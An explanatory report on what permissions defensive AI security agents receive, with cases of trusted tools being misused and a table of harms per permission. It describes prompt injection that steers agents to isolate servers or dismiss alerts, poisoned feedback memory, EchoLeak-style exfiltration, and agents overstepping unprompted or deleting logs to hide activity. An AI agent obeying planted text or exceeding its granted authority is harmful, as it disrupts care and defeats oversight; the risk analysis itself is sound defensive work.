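# Giving AI agents security tools: how defensive permissions can be misused and how to limit them

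## Security tools, permissions and AI agents

Organisations defend their computer networks with specialised software and with people who read its output and decide how to respond. Security companies now sell AI agents that do some of those people's work. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. A defensive agent is an AI agent that works on intrusion detection, incident response, patching or network defence. It needs permissions, which are rights to read certain data or take certain actions on certain systems. The same permissions can cause damage if, for example, an agent allowed to disconnect infected computers from the network disconnects a healthy one.

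Security analysts usually work in a security operations centre, the unit that watches an organisation's systems and handles attacks. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) divides the centre's work into detection, analysis and response. Junior analysts sort the incoming alerts, where false alarms are the main problem, and pass the serious ones to senior colleagues. There are too many alerts for too few analysts, and one estimate cited in the survey puts labour at 80% of a typical centre's budget. Attackers are also quick. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, puts the average "breakout time", the time an intruder needs to get from the first machine to the next, at 29 minutes, and the fastest at 27 seconds. CrowdStrike sells automated response and so has an interest in such figures, but even a much slower intruder can reach a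 second machine overnight, before an analyst sees the alert in the morning.

A hypothetical hospital has 5,000 computers, including desktops on the wards, servers that hold patient records, and machines that control scanners and laboratory equipment. Its small security team works during the day, with one person on call at night. The hospital is considering a single AI agent that would read its logs, isolate machines that look compromised and install patches, and it has to decide which permissions to give that agent.

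### What the tools do

A SIEM (security information and event management) system gathers telemetry in one place and raises alerts. Telemetry means the logs, alerts and other records that systems send to security tools. The US National Security Agency describes a SIEM's job as collecting, aggregating and correlating log data (NSA, 2025). Most of the correlating follows fixed rules, such as raising an alert when a hundred failed logins on one account are followed by a successful one. A SIEM has to read records from almost every system but doesn't need to change anything on them. Read access can still be harmful, because an outsider who read the hospital's logs would learn which accounts have administrator rights, who works at night and which servers connect to the patient database.

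EDR (endpoint detection and response) software monitors individual computers and can act on them through a small program, called a sensor, that runs on every machine. CrowdStrike's sensor records the commands, scripts, file activity and network connections of every application. CrowdStrike's customers can also isolate a machine, cutting its network connections so that an attack cannot spread from it. EDR therefore needs deep access to each computer.

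A firewall allows or blocks traffic between networks according to a list of rules. To apply them, it has to read where the traffic comes from and where it is going. Permission to edit the rules matters most, because one new rule can block an attacker's address, cut a hospital's link to an outside laboratory, or let stolen data leave the network.

Vulnerability scanners look for known weaknesses by comparing the observed state of networks, systems and applications with information about known flaws, wrong settings and missing updates, according to Tanium, a maker of device management software. A thorough scan usually requires logging in to each machine. The scanner does not need to change anything, but its report lists the hospital's weak points.

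A patch system installs the updates that close those weaknesses. Tenable, which sells scanners and patching software, lets customers roll out a patch in waves, starting with a few machines, and require approvals along the way. The system still needs administrator rights to install software, and an account that can install software on a computer can do nearly anything to it.

Of these tools, an endpoint management system has the greatest reach, meaning the number and importance of the systems that one permission can affect. Administrators use it to configure, update or wipe an organisation's computers and phones from one console, and a single policy could apply to all 5,000 of the hospital's machines. Microsoft's system, Intune, already includes an agent that turns plain-language instructions into recommended settings, from which an administrator can create a policy for devices.

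### Accounts, roles and tokens

Permissions belong to accounts, which are identities that a system recognises, such as a nurse's login or the account a backup program runs under. A role is a named bundle of permissions that an administrator can give to many accounts. A "security reader", for example, may look at alerts but not close them. A credential, such as a password or a cryptographic key, proves that whoever logs in has a right to the account. After login, the system usually issues an access token, a string of characters that software sends with each later request in place of the password. Until a token expires, many systems will accept it from anyone who holds it.

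Microsoft offers two kinds of account for its security agents. The customer can create a dedicated identity with its own permissions or connect an existing user's account, in which case the agent inherits all of that user's permissions. Microsoft recommends the dedicated identity. According to Microsoft's *Deploy and Configure IRM Alert Triage Agent*, this keeps the agent's permissions separate from any administrator's credentials, so a compromised administrator account does less damage. Microsoft also warns that a user account connected to its alert triage agent will not work with two features designed for temporary access, because the agent has to run in the background for long periods, so the account holds its permissions continuously.

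Least privilege, the rule that an account gets only the permissions its task requires, is hard to keep when an agent uses the account of a person with a different job. Microsoft's *Vulnerability Remediation Agent* describes an Intune agent, in limited preview in May 2026, that recommends patches and needs only read-only roles. By default, it runs with the identity and permissions of the administrator who set it up. When its sign-in is renewed, it switches to the account of whoever renews it. An administrator has to start each run manually and cannot then stop or pause it. According to Microsoft's *Use the Vulnerability Remediation Agent*, marking a fix as applied changes nothing on any device, so the extra permissions should go unused in normal operation. They would matter if someone took over the agent's session.

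### When a language model chooses the actions

Some security software already acts without waiting for a human. Many security centres use playbooks, which are fixed sequences of response steps. Petri's *Ignite 2025* (2025) reports that Microsoft's security suite, Defender, isolates computers and disables accounts during an attack. But a person writes each playbook in advance, and someone else can read and test it.

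*LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as working in a loop. The agent observes the current state, such as an alert or a tool's output, then selects an action, carries it out and reasons over the result to choose the next one. It may repeat this many times. Because the agent chooses each action as it goes, nobody can review the full sequence in advance. A scripted playbook might run under an account with broad rights but use the same few on every run. An agent could use any right that its tools expose, so its permissions have to set the limits that the script set for the playbook.

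The other change is in what the software reads. A playbook checks particular fields in an alert, whereas a language model reads whole emails, file names and log entries as language. This exposes it to prompt injection, in which the model treats text planted in that material as an instruction. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, trace the problem to a failure to separate instructions from data. This is a particular problem for defensive agents because attackers write much of what they have to read.

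Nie and colleagues reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers on security agents and concluded that researchers had built agents that could act but did not yet have bounded authority or auditable behaviour. This conclusion applies to research prototypes. Commercial products have permission settings and activity logs, but vary widely in what they let the agent do.

### Defensive agents on sale in 2026

Google's agent mainly advises. Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* says it starts five minutes after an alert by default, so that late records can arrive. It searches the logs, checks file fingerprints and internet addresses against Google's threat data, and works out which program on a machine started which. Then it gives a verdict (real threat or false alarm), a confidence level and suggestions for what the analyst might check next. An investigation takes 60 seconds on average and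 20 minutes at most. By June 2026 the agent was on general sale and had investigated more than 5 million alerts, according to Google figures reported in TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds*. Google also says the agent supports closing alerts and fixing problems. If a customer connects its verdicts to software that acts on them, the resulting system does more than advise.

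Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent changes alerts but not machines. It closes alerts it judges to be false alarms and leaves incidents open for an analyst when it judges the threat real. The permissions Microsoft lists are reading basic security data, managing alerts and, for suspected phishing, reading the contents of emails. In May 2026 the phishing version was on general sale, while triage of cloud and identity alerts was still in preview. Microsoft (2026) reports that the agent saves St. Luke's University Health Network, a hospital group, more than 200 analyst hours a month, but that figure doesn't measure how many real attacks the agent wrongly dismissed.

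In answers written for the preview period, Microsoft points out that none of its six security agents at that time took irreversible actions. An analyst can always reopen an alert that was closed by mistake, but an intruder can continue the attack until the analyst notices the error.

Palo Alto Networks sells AI agents that can act on machines. Its *Manage Cortex AgentiX agents* includes one that contains threats on computers and networks and handles patching, one that cleans up firewalls, and one that writes and updates scripts. An agent can use only the actions assigned to it and can never exceed the permissions of the person making the request. If that person may isolate a computer, an agent assigned that action may do so too. The company's *Agentic Assistant security* adds that sensitive actions require the user's approval and that an audit record shows which agent ran each action and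 for whom. Customers can mark additional actions as sensitive, as the company's *Key components and concepts* explains. If a hospital does not label its own custom actions, some of them may run without approval.

Tenable's Hexa AI, on general sale since May 20, 2026 according to Tenable (2026), can go as far as installing patches. In a demonstration in Tenable's *Beating the Mythos clock*, a user types a request to patch the critical vulnerabilities on one named server. The agent finds the server's vulnerabilities, selects those that Tenable's own scoring rates as critical, and triggers the patch system to install the fixes. The customer decides which steps, if any, need a person's approval.

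CrowdStrike (2026) also lets customers set the autonomy of each workflow, from human approval to "fully autonomous execution", in a workspace that was in public preview in September 2026. Knowing which product an organization uses therefore tells you little about how much autonomy the product has there. For example, two hospitals could buy the same software, and one could use it only for advice while the other lets it act unsupervised.

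### Four ways a permission turns to harm

Intruders have long used tools already installed and trusted in a victim's network, such as administrative software, instead of custom malware. This practice, known as living off the land, is hard to spot because the tools are supposed to be there. A defensive agent is one more trusted tool, with unusually good access. Intruders can cause damage through exfiltration, which is copying data out of an organisation without authorisation, or through disruption, which is making systems or data unavailable, for instance by wiping, isolating or misconfiguring machines. The hospital's agent could be used for either, and there are four routes to such misuse.

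**An outsider can steer the agent** by placing text in an email or log entry that the model treats as an instruction. The agent might then isolate the patient-record servers or dismiss the alert that would have exposed the intruder, all without the outsider logging in to anything. If the agent learns from feedback, the effect can last. Microsoft's phishing agent, for example, can remember an analyst's advice that mail from a certain training company is safe. A false lesson would keep affecting its decisions until someone found it, so Microsoft lets administrators restrict who can give the agent feedback, and inspect or delete what it has stored.

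**An outsider steals the agent's credentials.** Anyone who holds the agent's access token may be able to send commands directly to the EDR system, without involving the language model. An attacker can also take over the account of someone authorized to instruct the agent. Microsoft describes attacks in which the attacker phished a developer's account and could then use that developer's coding agent, even though nothing was wrong with the agent itself.

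**An authorised user misuses the agent.** A hospital technician with a grudge or too much curiosity asks the agent for things the job does not require. Under Palo Alto's rule, the agent can do no more than the technician could do alone, although the same person may both request and approve a sensitive action. Giving the agent a dedicated identity makes this misuse harder to prevent. It protects against stolen administrator accounts, but the agent may then hold rights that some of its users lack, and they can use those rights through the agent. Microsoft tells customers to check that the people overseeing its triage agent have permissions equal to or higher than the agent's. It also warns that the Intune patching agent's suggestions may show administrators data from outside their assigned scope.

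**The agent errs or oversteps unprompted.** It might mistake a routine software update for an attack and isolate the computer that runs a medical scanner while a patient is waiting, or respond to an obstacle with a broader measure than anyone asked for. There is no attacker to catch, and every action comes from the right account with valid credentials. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) partly covers such cases when it lists "emergent behaviors" among the risks of AI agents, alongside privilege escalation and gaps in accountability.

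A defence against one route to misuse may not stop the others. For example, filtering hostile text out of emails will not stop someone who has stolen a token, and making tokens expire within minutes will not stop the agent from reaching a wrong verdict. But a permission the agent never received cannot be misused by any route. Led by Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC), six national agencies from five countries, including CISA, produced *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They warned against giving agents broad or unrestricted access and advised starting with low-risk tasks, as TechInformed reported. They also suggested considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all, since simplifying or dropping the task may carry less risk. The hospital therefore has three decisions to make about one purchase. An agent that reads logs can leak them, one that isolates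 machines can close a ward, and one that installs patches can put software on all 5,000 computers, so agreeing to the first is no reason to agree to the other two.

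## Intrusions in which trusted tools were used against their owners

In May 2023, CISA and its partners warned that intruders working for the Chinese state were hiding in American networks. Security researchers call the group Volt Typhoon. Private companies had identified its activity in networks across critical infrastructure, the sectors that supply services such as power, water and transport. The group used administration tools built into Windows, so its activity looked like routine system and network traffic. Logs at default settings recorded little of it, and the group installed no new programs that EDR products might have flagged.

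A second advisory on the group followed in February 2024, along with a guide for defenders that CISA wrote with nine other agencies from the US and four allied countries. According to CISA (2024), both Chinese and Russian state groups had broken into critical infrastructure organisations by living off the land and kept their access. In one recent case that CISA investigated, intruders who lived off the land throughout had long-term access and had compromised the domain controller, the server that checks logins for a whole Windows network.

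The guide also covers the software that organisations buy to manage and protect their machines. EDR, patch management and device management systems need high privileges to work, and they can run commands on every client machine, including domain controllers. An intruder who reached the hospital's patch console could therefore run commands on 5,000 computers without breaking into each one.

CISA's red teams, testers who attack an organisation's network to find its weaknesses, often live off the land too, and defenders rarely detect them. The guide gives no detection rate, and ordinary intruders may get caught more often because government testers may be more skilled than most criminals. Still, the finding suggests that the public record is incomplete. Unnoticed intrusions go unreported, so the known cases lean towards attacks that someone caught or that did obvious damage.

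### Why defenders miss it

Many organisations have no baseline record of normal activity to compare unusual activity against. Security staff often work separately from the IT staff who run the systems, so an analyst who sees an administrator log in to a server at midnight may not know whether this is planned maintenance. CISA found that an investigation in a large organisation can take several months, and the intruder expands their access in the meantime.

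EDR software doesn't necessarily help, because some vendors assume that an operating system's built-in tools are safe. Administrators who worry that EDR will block their work also ask for exceptions. CISA's red teams often found powerful administrative tools open to every user. Defenders also search for traces known from earlier attacks, such as particular file names, which an attacker can easily change.

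Default logging settings leave out much of the detail that would distinguish an intruder from an administrator, and some vendors charge extra for records that include it. Even with good logs, analysts have to find a few malicious events among a very large number of harmless ones.

Part of that noise comes from the defenders' own automation. Vulnerability scanners and automated management accounts frequently take highly privileged actions that look suspicious, and these overwhelm analysts unless someone has labelled them properly. Attackers seek out such accounts because the accounts often have more privileges than they need and lack multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password).

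A defensive agent would be another account of this kind. It would read logs from everywhere, work through the night and sometimes cut a server off from the network. If an intruder used the hospital's agent to isolate servers at 3 a.m., an analyst might well think the agent was doing its job. The guide recommends measures including baselines and central logs that intruders cannot alter, but warns that nothing will prevent or detect all such activity.

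### Velociraptor, a security tool that intruders brought with them

Some intruders take over a legitimate tool that the victim already runs, while others install one of their own. Sophos' *Velociraptor incident response tool abused for remote access* describes both methods among attackers who misuse remote management software. An intruder who takes over an installed tool inherits the permissions its owner gave it, so narrower permissions would have limited the damage. The owner's decisions about its own security software have little effect on a tool the intruder installs, because that tool runs with whatever rights the intruder has already gained.

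Velociraptor is an open-source program that security teams install on computers to collect evidence and respond to attacks. In August 2025, Sophos, a security company, investigated an intrusion in which the attacker had installed it on a victim's machine. The attacker used it to download a code editor with a remote access feature, probably to open a connection to a server they controlled. When the attacker switched that feature on, Sophos's monitoring raised an alert. Sophos's analysts advised the customer, who quickly isolated the machine. The attacker got no further. Sophos thinks the attacker would probably have deployed ransomware next, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment.

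Cisco Talos (2025), Cisco's security research group, responded to another attack that month, which severely affected the victim's systems. The intruders installed an outdated version of Velociraptor on several servers to keep their access, copied data out, and then encrypted Windows servers and virtual machines with three kinds of ransomware. Talos had too little of the victim's data to establish how they first got in. The earliest clear signs it found were attempts in mid-August to gain higher privileges and move between machines. Talos attributes the attack, with moderate confidence, to a group it suspects is based in China.

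After the defenders isolated a machine, Talos saw Velociraptor start on it several more times. Isolating a computer does not remove the software on it, so the defenders still had to clean the machine.

The intruders in that case also used the victim's own management system to disable some of its defences, and permissions on that system did matter. They created administrator accounts and changed the central policies for the organisation's Windows computers to turn off parts of Microsoft's antivirus protection.

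The Sophos and Talos reports list the same control server for Velociraptor, so they probably describe the same operators and are not independent evidence of a trend. Intruders also bring in other kinds of legitimate software. The FBI and partner agencies reported in 2025 that the criminal group Scattered Spider had posed as company helpdesk staff and persuaded employees to run commercial remote access tools.

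A security tool that attackers bring in from outside is easier to detect because it should not be there. Sophos advises treating any unauthorised use of Velociraptor as a warning of ransomware. In a hospital that has never used Velociraptor, a single copy on a ward computer is clear cause for alarm, but if the hospital's own security team runs the program on every machine, an analyst has to work out who is controlling it.

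### Stryker and the wipe function

The attack on Stryker, an American medical technology company, seems to have been of the other kind. Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) confirm that an attack on March 11 disrupted its internal Microsoft systems worldwide, along with order processing, manufacturing and shipping. Some procedures that needed patient-specific implants had to be rescheduled because shipments were late. Stryker said that its medical products were unaffected and safe to use, and that it started its incident response plan "upon detecting this incident". It did not describe the first sign of the attack.

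Stryker's operations did not fully recover until the first week of April, according to MedTech Dive. The company told investors that the attack had a material impact on its first quarter, though it kept its forecast for the full year.

According to The Record's *FBI takes down leak sites tied to Iran’s Ministry of Intelligence*, US prosecutors said some Maryland hospitals temporarily cut their connections to Stryker for fear of the attack. Clinicians had to rely on radio consultation and verbal descriptions, and prosecutors concluded that the attack had in some cases interfered with emergency care. They also described a Stryker employee at a Maryland hospital who struggled to work after the attack wiped their device.

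How the attackers did this is less certain. A week after the attack, CISA (2026) published an alert, with contributions from Stryker and Microsoft, on preventing similar misuse of legitimate endpoint management software. Its advice centres on Microsoft's Intune and includes requiring a second administrator's approval for actions such as wiping a device. This is official support for the view that the attackers misused a management system, but CISA does not state in the alert that they used it to wipe devices.

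The account of how the attackers wiped Stryker's devices comes from press reports. TechTarget's *CISA urges companies to bolster Microsoft Intune systems after Stryker cyberattack* reports that Cisco Talos thought the attackers had probably reached Stryker's Intune console, and that they then reportedly used its built-in wipe function to reset company devices. McCann (2026), in *Stryker Cyberattackers Used Microsoft Intune to Wipe Thousands of Devices*, traces the account to a source who spoke to the news site BleepingComputer, so the number of outlets repeating it overstates how well it is confirmed. The account is still consistent with CISA's alert and with the prosecutors' description of a wiped device.

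The number of devices is much less certain. Handala, the group that claimed the attack, said it had wiped more than 200,000 servers, phones and other systems and had forced Stryker to close offices in 79 countries. The Record reports the same figure as fact but names no source. Cybersecurity Dive reports thousands. Stryker's updates of March 13 to 23 give no number. The safest reading is that the attackers wiped thousands of devices and that the larger figure is their own claim.

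Accounts of data theft also conflict. Handala claimed to have taken about 50 terabytes. McCann reports that Stryker's investigators had found no indication of exfiltration, but The Record says that the group posted information stolen from the company on one of its websites. The Justice Department seized that site and three others, and says Iran's intelligence ministry used them to post stolen data and claim credit for attacks. Its announcement refers to an attack on an unnamed medical technology company that matches the attack on Stryker, but mentions only that the group claimed credit for it. Handala had reason to exaggerate for publicity, and Stryker's early findings could change.

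For the first few days, Stryker reported no sign of malware. On March 23, it said investigators had found a malicious file that the attackers had used to run commands and hide their activity, though the file could not spread. The Justice Department described a "destructive malware attack". The attackers therefore seem to have used more than Stryker's own tools, even if those tools were enough for the wiping itself.

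Companies keep a wipe function so that an administrator can erase a lost laptop before a stranger reads the files. That job involves one device at a time, and perhaps a few in a week. If the press accounts are right, the attackers at Stryker could use the same function on thousands of devices. The hospital's agent could also have far more reach than its job requires if the hospital let it wipe a stolen laptop without limiting how many machines it could wipe.

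### Backup services with access to their customers' data

Outside suppliers can also hold permissions. ConnectWise sells software to managed service providers, companies that run IT systems for other organisations. These providers use its backup service to copy their clients' data from Microsoft 365, Microsoft's online office software (Jones, 2026, *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service as hacker targets Microsoft 365 users*). The service therefore has access to files, team messages and staff directories at many organisations.

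In October 2026, intruders gained control of the identities that ConnectWise's backup software used to sign in to its customers' systems. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the attack to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state. Kapko's *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (2026) reports that the intruders tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customer environments, at 2,900 attempts per minute. In some of them, access meant for copying and restoring data let the intruders change credentials, groups and privileged roles, which determine who controls a customer's systems. Microsoft pointed out that an application with high privileges could open access beyond its original purpose.

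The confirmed damage is more limited than the number of attempts might suggest. Microsoft did not say how many customers the intruders had compromised, and noted that a successful sign-in does not prove data theft. ConnectWise said it had no evidence that its partners' backup data had been compromised.

Jones dates ConnectWise's first detection to October 14, but Coker (2026), in *Microsoft*, writes that the company saw suspicious activity on October 15 and found the unauthorised access to its application identities on October 17. ConnectWise then took the backup service and two related services offline to contain the attack, without giving its customers a say in the timing. According to Kovar (2026), in *ConnectWise CTO*, more than 2,300 of the company's partners went without the backup service until October 28.

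David Raissipour, ConnectWise's technology chief, told Kovar that the company could not see what had happened inside its customers' Microsoft systems. An attacker posing as the backup software could connect to a customer without going through ConnectWise, so customers had to check their own systems for unauthorised changes. The hospital would face the same problem if a vendor ran its defensive agent as an online service, because the vendor's activity log might not record someone using the agent's credentials elsewhere.

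Commvault, another backup provider, was in this position before ConnectWise. Digital Watch's *CISA* covers the agency's 2025 warning about the company, whose stored credentials may have given intruders access to customers' Microsoft 365 systems. In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) described an attack on a single organisation that did not involve a backup provider. It began with a compromised identity and grew into the theft of data from the organisation's office software, file storage and production systems.

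### Administrators who attacked their own employers

Some people who misuse administrative tools don't need to break in. Daniel Rhyne was an infrastructure engineer at Messer North America, a supplier of industrial and medical gases. On November 25, 2023, the company's other administrators received notices that someone had reset the passwords of an administrator account and hundreds of user accounts. They then found the remaining administrator accounts were gone. An email later that day demanded 20 bitcoin, worth about $750,000 at the time, and threatened to shut down 40 servers a day for ten days.

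Investigators found that Rhyne had scheduled tasks to delete 13 administrator accounts, change the passwords of 301 users and change the local administrator passwords on 254 servers and 3,284 workstations (Topping, 2026, *Messer North America engineer sentenced for New Jersey network sabotage*). These figures describe his plan, and the criminal complaint does not establish that every machine locked its users out. Public records also do not show how long the lockout lasted or whether it affected gas deliveries. In September 2026, a judge sentenced Rhyne to 32 months in prison.

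Rhyne's case resembles the hospital's situation in scale, since he targeted roughly 3,500 machines from inside one company. It was also detected quickly, when automatic notices reached people he had not yet locked out, though he had already deleted the other administrator accounts by then.

Topping also describes a former IT employee of an Iowa school district whose credentials still worked after he left. He used them to delete accounts and revoke staff access, and the district suspended classes for several hours in January 2025. An agent's credentials could also keep working after they are no longer needed, for example if the hospital ended a trial of the product and nobody removed the account.

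### How far the cases apply to an AI agent

None of these attacks depended on the victim having an AI agent. The ConnectWise intruders used their own agents, which ran on ARTEX, an open-source system for automated security testing. Kapko reports that the group used ARTEX to speed up scanning, password guessing and the misuse of trusted applications. But the intruders could enter customers' systems because they controlled a backup application's identities, and a person with the same credentials could also have signed in, though more slowly.

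The cases therefore give a realistic idea of the harm possible when credentials are stolen or authorised users turn hostile, but they are poor evidence about language models. Permission to wipe devices or change passwords can be used to do the same damage whether a person, a script or an agent holds it. If the hospital gave its agent the wipe function for all 5,000 machines, someone who stole the agent's access token might be able to do what the attackers reportedly did to Stryker. A technician with a grudge could try asking the agent to do something similar.

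These cases don't show how often text planted in an email would mislead an agent, or how often an agent would isolate the wrong machine. Answering those questions requires experiments with agents. The cases also don't show whether adding an agent raises the total risk. An agent adds an account that someone could steal, but it might also spot an intruder whom a tired analyst would miss. At Messer, an agent might have found the scheduled tasks before they ran, or might equally have mistaken them for routine maintenance by a senior engineer.

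The speed of attacks is the strongest argument in this record for using an agent. Coker reports that Storm-0940 often gained privileged access within three hours of first targeting an organisation, and Raissipour argues that people reading logs can no longer keep up with such attacks. He was defending a company that had just suffered such an attack, but the hospital, with one person on call at night, would also have trouble keeping up. An agent that can read the logs and isolate one suspicious computer would help, and it would not need permission to wipe 5,000 computers.

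## Listing what each permission could do if misused

Before choosing any limits, the hospital needs a list of the permissions its agent would receive and the worst that could follow from each. The list should describe effects rather than causes, because a stolen token, a planted email and an honest mistake can all end in the same outage. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends asking what data and systems an agent can reach, and then what its "maximum completed effect" is, meaning the most serious result it can produce before a person or another system has to make a decision. An agent that drafts firewall rules could produce a bad draft, while one that applies them could cut the hospital off from its outside laboratory.

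If the hospital's agent could use every permission without asking anyone, the list might look like this:

| Permission | Legitimate use | Possible exfiltration | Possible disruption | Reach | Reversibility | Record left behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search logs | Trace an attack across systems | Personal data, credentials, a picture of the network | Little | Every system that sends logs | None once data has left | Search history |
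| Read files on a machine | Collect a suspicious file | Any file on the machine, including patient records | Little | One machine per request, but any monitored machine | None once data has left | Session and command log |
| Isolate a machine | Stop an attack from spreading | None alone | The machine loses its network connection | One machine per request, up to all 5,000 | Good, but delayed care stays delayed | Action history |
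| Stop a process | Halt malware | None alone | A clinical program closes | One program per request | Good, except for unsaved work | Action history |
| Disable an account | Lock out an intruder | None alone | Staff or automated services lose access | One account, which may run many systems | Good while an administrator can still log in | Account audit log |
| Change a firewall rule | Block an attacker's address | Opens a path out | Cuts links between networks | Everything behind the firewall | Good for the rule, none for data that has left | Firewall change log |
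| Run arbitrary commands | Investigate or repair an unusual fault | Anything the machine can reach | Deleted data, stopped systems | The machine and whatever its credentials open | Possibly none | Command log, if stored elsewhere |
| Change detection rules | Catch new attacks, reduce false alarms | Hides copying | Hides attacks or blocks good programs | Every monitored machine | Good for the rule, none for events never stored | Settings history |

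The last two columns depend heavily on the product. Microsoft keeps an isolated computer connected to its security service, so an administrator can release it remotely. But a computer that sends all its traffic through a VPN (an encrypted link to another network) cannot reach that service once isolated, and someone may have to release it in person. Microsoft also requires a comment with every isolation request, but the agent would write that comment, so the record would show its stated reason but not whether that reason was correct.

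### Why read access can do harm

Searching logs and reading files can expose sensitive information, a risk that is easy to miss because these actions disrupt almost nothing. *SDLog* (2025), a paper on finding sensitive information in logs, lists network addresses, host names, usernames, file paths and configuration details among the items that are commonly sensitive. Together they can show an outsider how the hospital's network is built.

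Some logs also contain sensitive data that should never be there. AWS's *Logging best practices* advises developers to keep out passwords, access tokens, encryption keys and health information. According to the Home Office's *Securing application logging*, someone who can read tokens and secrets in logs may be able to impersonate users and gain higher privileges. In *Towards Secure Logging*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 101 security problems in the logging code of 63 open-source projects and sorted them into four categories, one of which was the exposure of sensitive information. They searched specifically for such problems, so their collection shows that these mistakes happen but not how often.

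Someone who copied the hospital's security logs could search them for credentials, as intruders did with stolen business records in August 2025. The intruders used stolen tokens from Salesloft Drift, a third-party application, to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce systems. According to Google, they then searched the data for passwords, cloud access keys and other tokens that might give access to other systems.

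A read permission can also be too wide even when no thief is involved. *When AI Agents in the SOC Become the New Insider* (Patel, 2025) describes a financial firm whose security agent queried HR and payroll data for context about an employee during a phishing investigation. Nobody had approved that use. Patel doesn't name the firm, so this is an anecdote. At the hospital, an agent investigating a nurse's login might similarly open the records of the patients she treated that day.

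### Why arbitrary commands undo the other limits

Elastic, which sells security software, lets customers grant a permission to run commands and scripts on monitored machines. The commands run under the same account as Elastic's own software, which normally has full control of the system. An agent with this permission can use commands to isolate a machine, stop a process or read a file, even if it has no separate permission for those actions. If the hospital granted only this permission and refused the other seven in the table, the agent could still do most of what the hospital had refused.

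The same problem can arise when a developer gives an agent a command line for a small job. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, published by the online security community OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), gives the example of an application that needs to write its output to a file. If it does this through a general command tool, it can run any other command as well. OWASP recommends giving it a tool that can only write files.

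If an agent misuses permission to run commands, a firewall elsewhere on the network can still stop data from leaving, and a log stored on another system can still show what happened. Products also differ in how much their command permissions allow. With Microsoft's remote access feature, an analyst can only run scripts already in a library, and PowerShell scripts need a valid signature unless the customer turns that check off. If an agent can run the library's scripts but not add new ones, its permission is much narrower than Elastic's. Permission to install patches needs the same scrutiny as permission to run commands.

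### Permissions that are dangerous together

OWASP also describes an assistant that summarises a person's incoming email. It only needs to read messages, but the plugin its developer chose can also send them. A hostile email could then make the assistant search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. Without the ability to send, the assistant could still read private messages but could not email them to anyone.

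*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) gives a similar example based on EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant. A user asks for a summary of an email thread, and the assistant sends earlier messages and attachments to an outsider. The assistant acts with the user's own permissions, so a check on whether the user may read those emails would pass.

A defensive agent can send data out in ways that nobody thinks of as outgoing channels. It might look up a suspicious link on an outside website, upload a file to an online malware scanner or update a ticket that a supplier can read. The model may also run on someone else's computers, and OpenAI notes that an agent running on a company's own machines may still send the model provider its prompts, the material it retrieves and the results from its tools. The hospital should list all these paths next to the permissions because, as OpenAI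 points out, requiring approval for outgoing email does not prevent disclosure through another permitted path.

Other combinations of permissions are also risky. An agent that can read files and change firewall rules could open a connection to send those files out. One that can isolate machines and disable accounts could lock out the administrators who would reconnect them, much as Rhyne removed his colleagues' accounts at Messer. The ability to change detection rules makes every other permission more dangerous, because the agent could use it to remove evidence of misuse. Write access to the logs would have a similar effect. Vakulov (2026), in *Governing Non-Human Identities in Agentic Systems*, warns that a compromised security agent could hide an intrusion by deleting log events. He would let an agent start an isolation but not alter access policies or network rules.

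Eight permissions make 28 pairs, few enough for a small team to check one by one. Splitting the permissions among several agents reduces the danger only if the agents cannot pass credentials or instructions to each other. In another of Sotiropoulos's examples, a coding agent's powerful access token leaks to an agent with fewer privileges, and an attacker then uses that agent to delete a private code repository. If the hospital's agents share tokens or act on each other's requests, the hospital should assess them as if one agent held all the permissions.

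### Estimating the damage

For actions that affect one machine at a time, the number of machines affected is roughly the number of actions per minute multiplied by the minutes until someone intervenes, up to the number of machines the agent can reach. If the agent isolates 200 computers a minute and someone stops it after 15 minutes, 3,000 of the hospital's 5,000 computers will have lost their network connection.

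The estimate assumes the figures of 200 and 15, and also that the agent can reach every computer and every request succeeds. CrowdStrike's *API Reference* advertises automated response across thousands of machines, so the scale is realistic, but the speed depends on the product. Microsoft accepts at most 100 isolation requests a minute and 1,500 an hour, so an agent using its software would disconnect 1,500 computers in the same 15 minutes.

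It is harder to predict how soon someone would intervene. On a weekday, the wards would be phoning the IT desk within minutes. At night, the one person on call has to wake up, log in and work out that the agent is the cause. At 200 isolations a minute, the whole hospital would be offline after 25 minutes. At Microsoft's limits it would take a little over three hours, still less than a night. Releasing the machines would take at least as long, because Microsoft's *Release device from isolation API* lists the same limits.

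Such an outage can happen without an attacker. Sotiropoulos describes a hypothetical case in which one agent mistakes harmless traffic for a coordinated attack, and other defensive agents accept the alert and start isolating parts of the network. The hospital can apply the same arithmetic to this case.

The number of computers disconnected is a crude measure of harm in a hospital. Suppose that 50 of the 5,000 computers control scanners and laboratory equipment. At 200 a minute, the agent could disconnect all 50 in 15 seconds, or in 30 seconds under Microsoft's limit. No human will intervene that fast, so the hospital has to decide in advance whether the agent may disconnect those computers at all.

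The formula works badly for exfiltration. Microsoft's remote access feature lets one user run five sessions at once and download files of up to 3 GB, but one small file could hold the name and diagnosis of every patient. Stopping the agent will not recover data that has already been copied out. For read permissions, it is more useful to identify the most sensitive data the agent could obtain with a single request.

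### Checking the list against published ones

Vendors recognise most of the same permissions but bundle them differently. Elastic has separate permissions for isolating machines, managing processes, handling files and running commands, which is close to the hospital's rows. CrowdStrike uses one write permission for both isolating a machine and reconnecting it. This lets an agent undo its own mistakes, but an intruder who controlled the agent could also reconnect a machine that the defenders had isolated.

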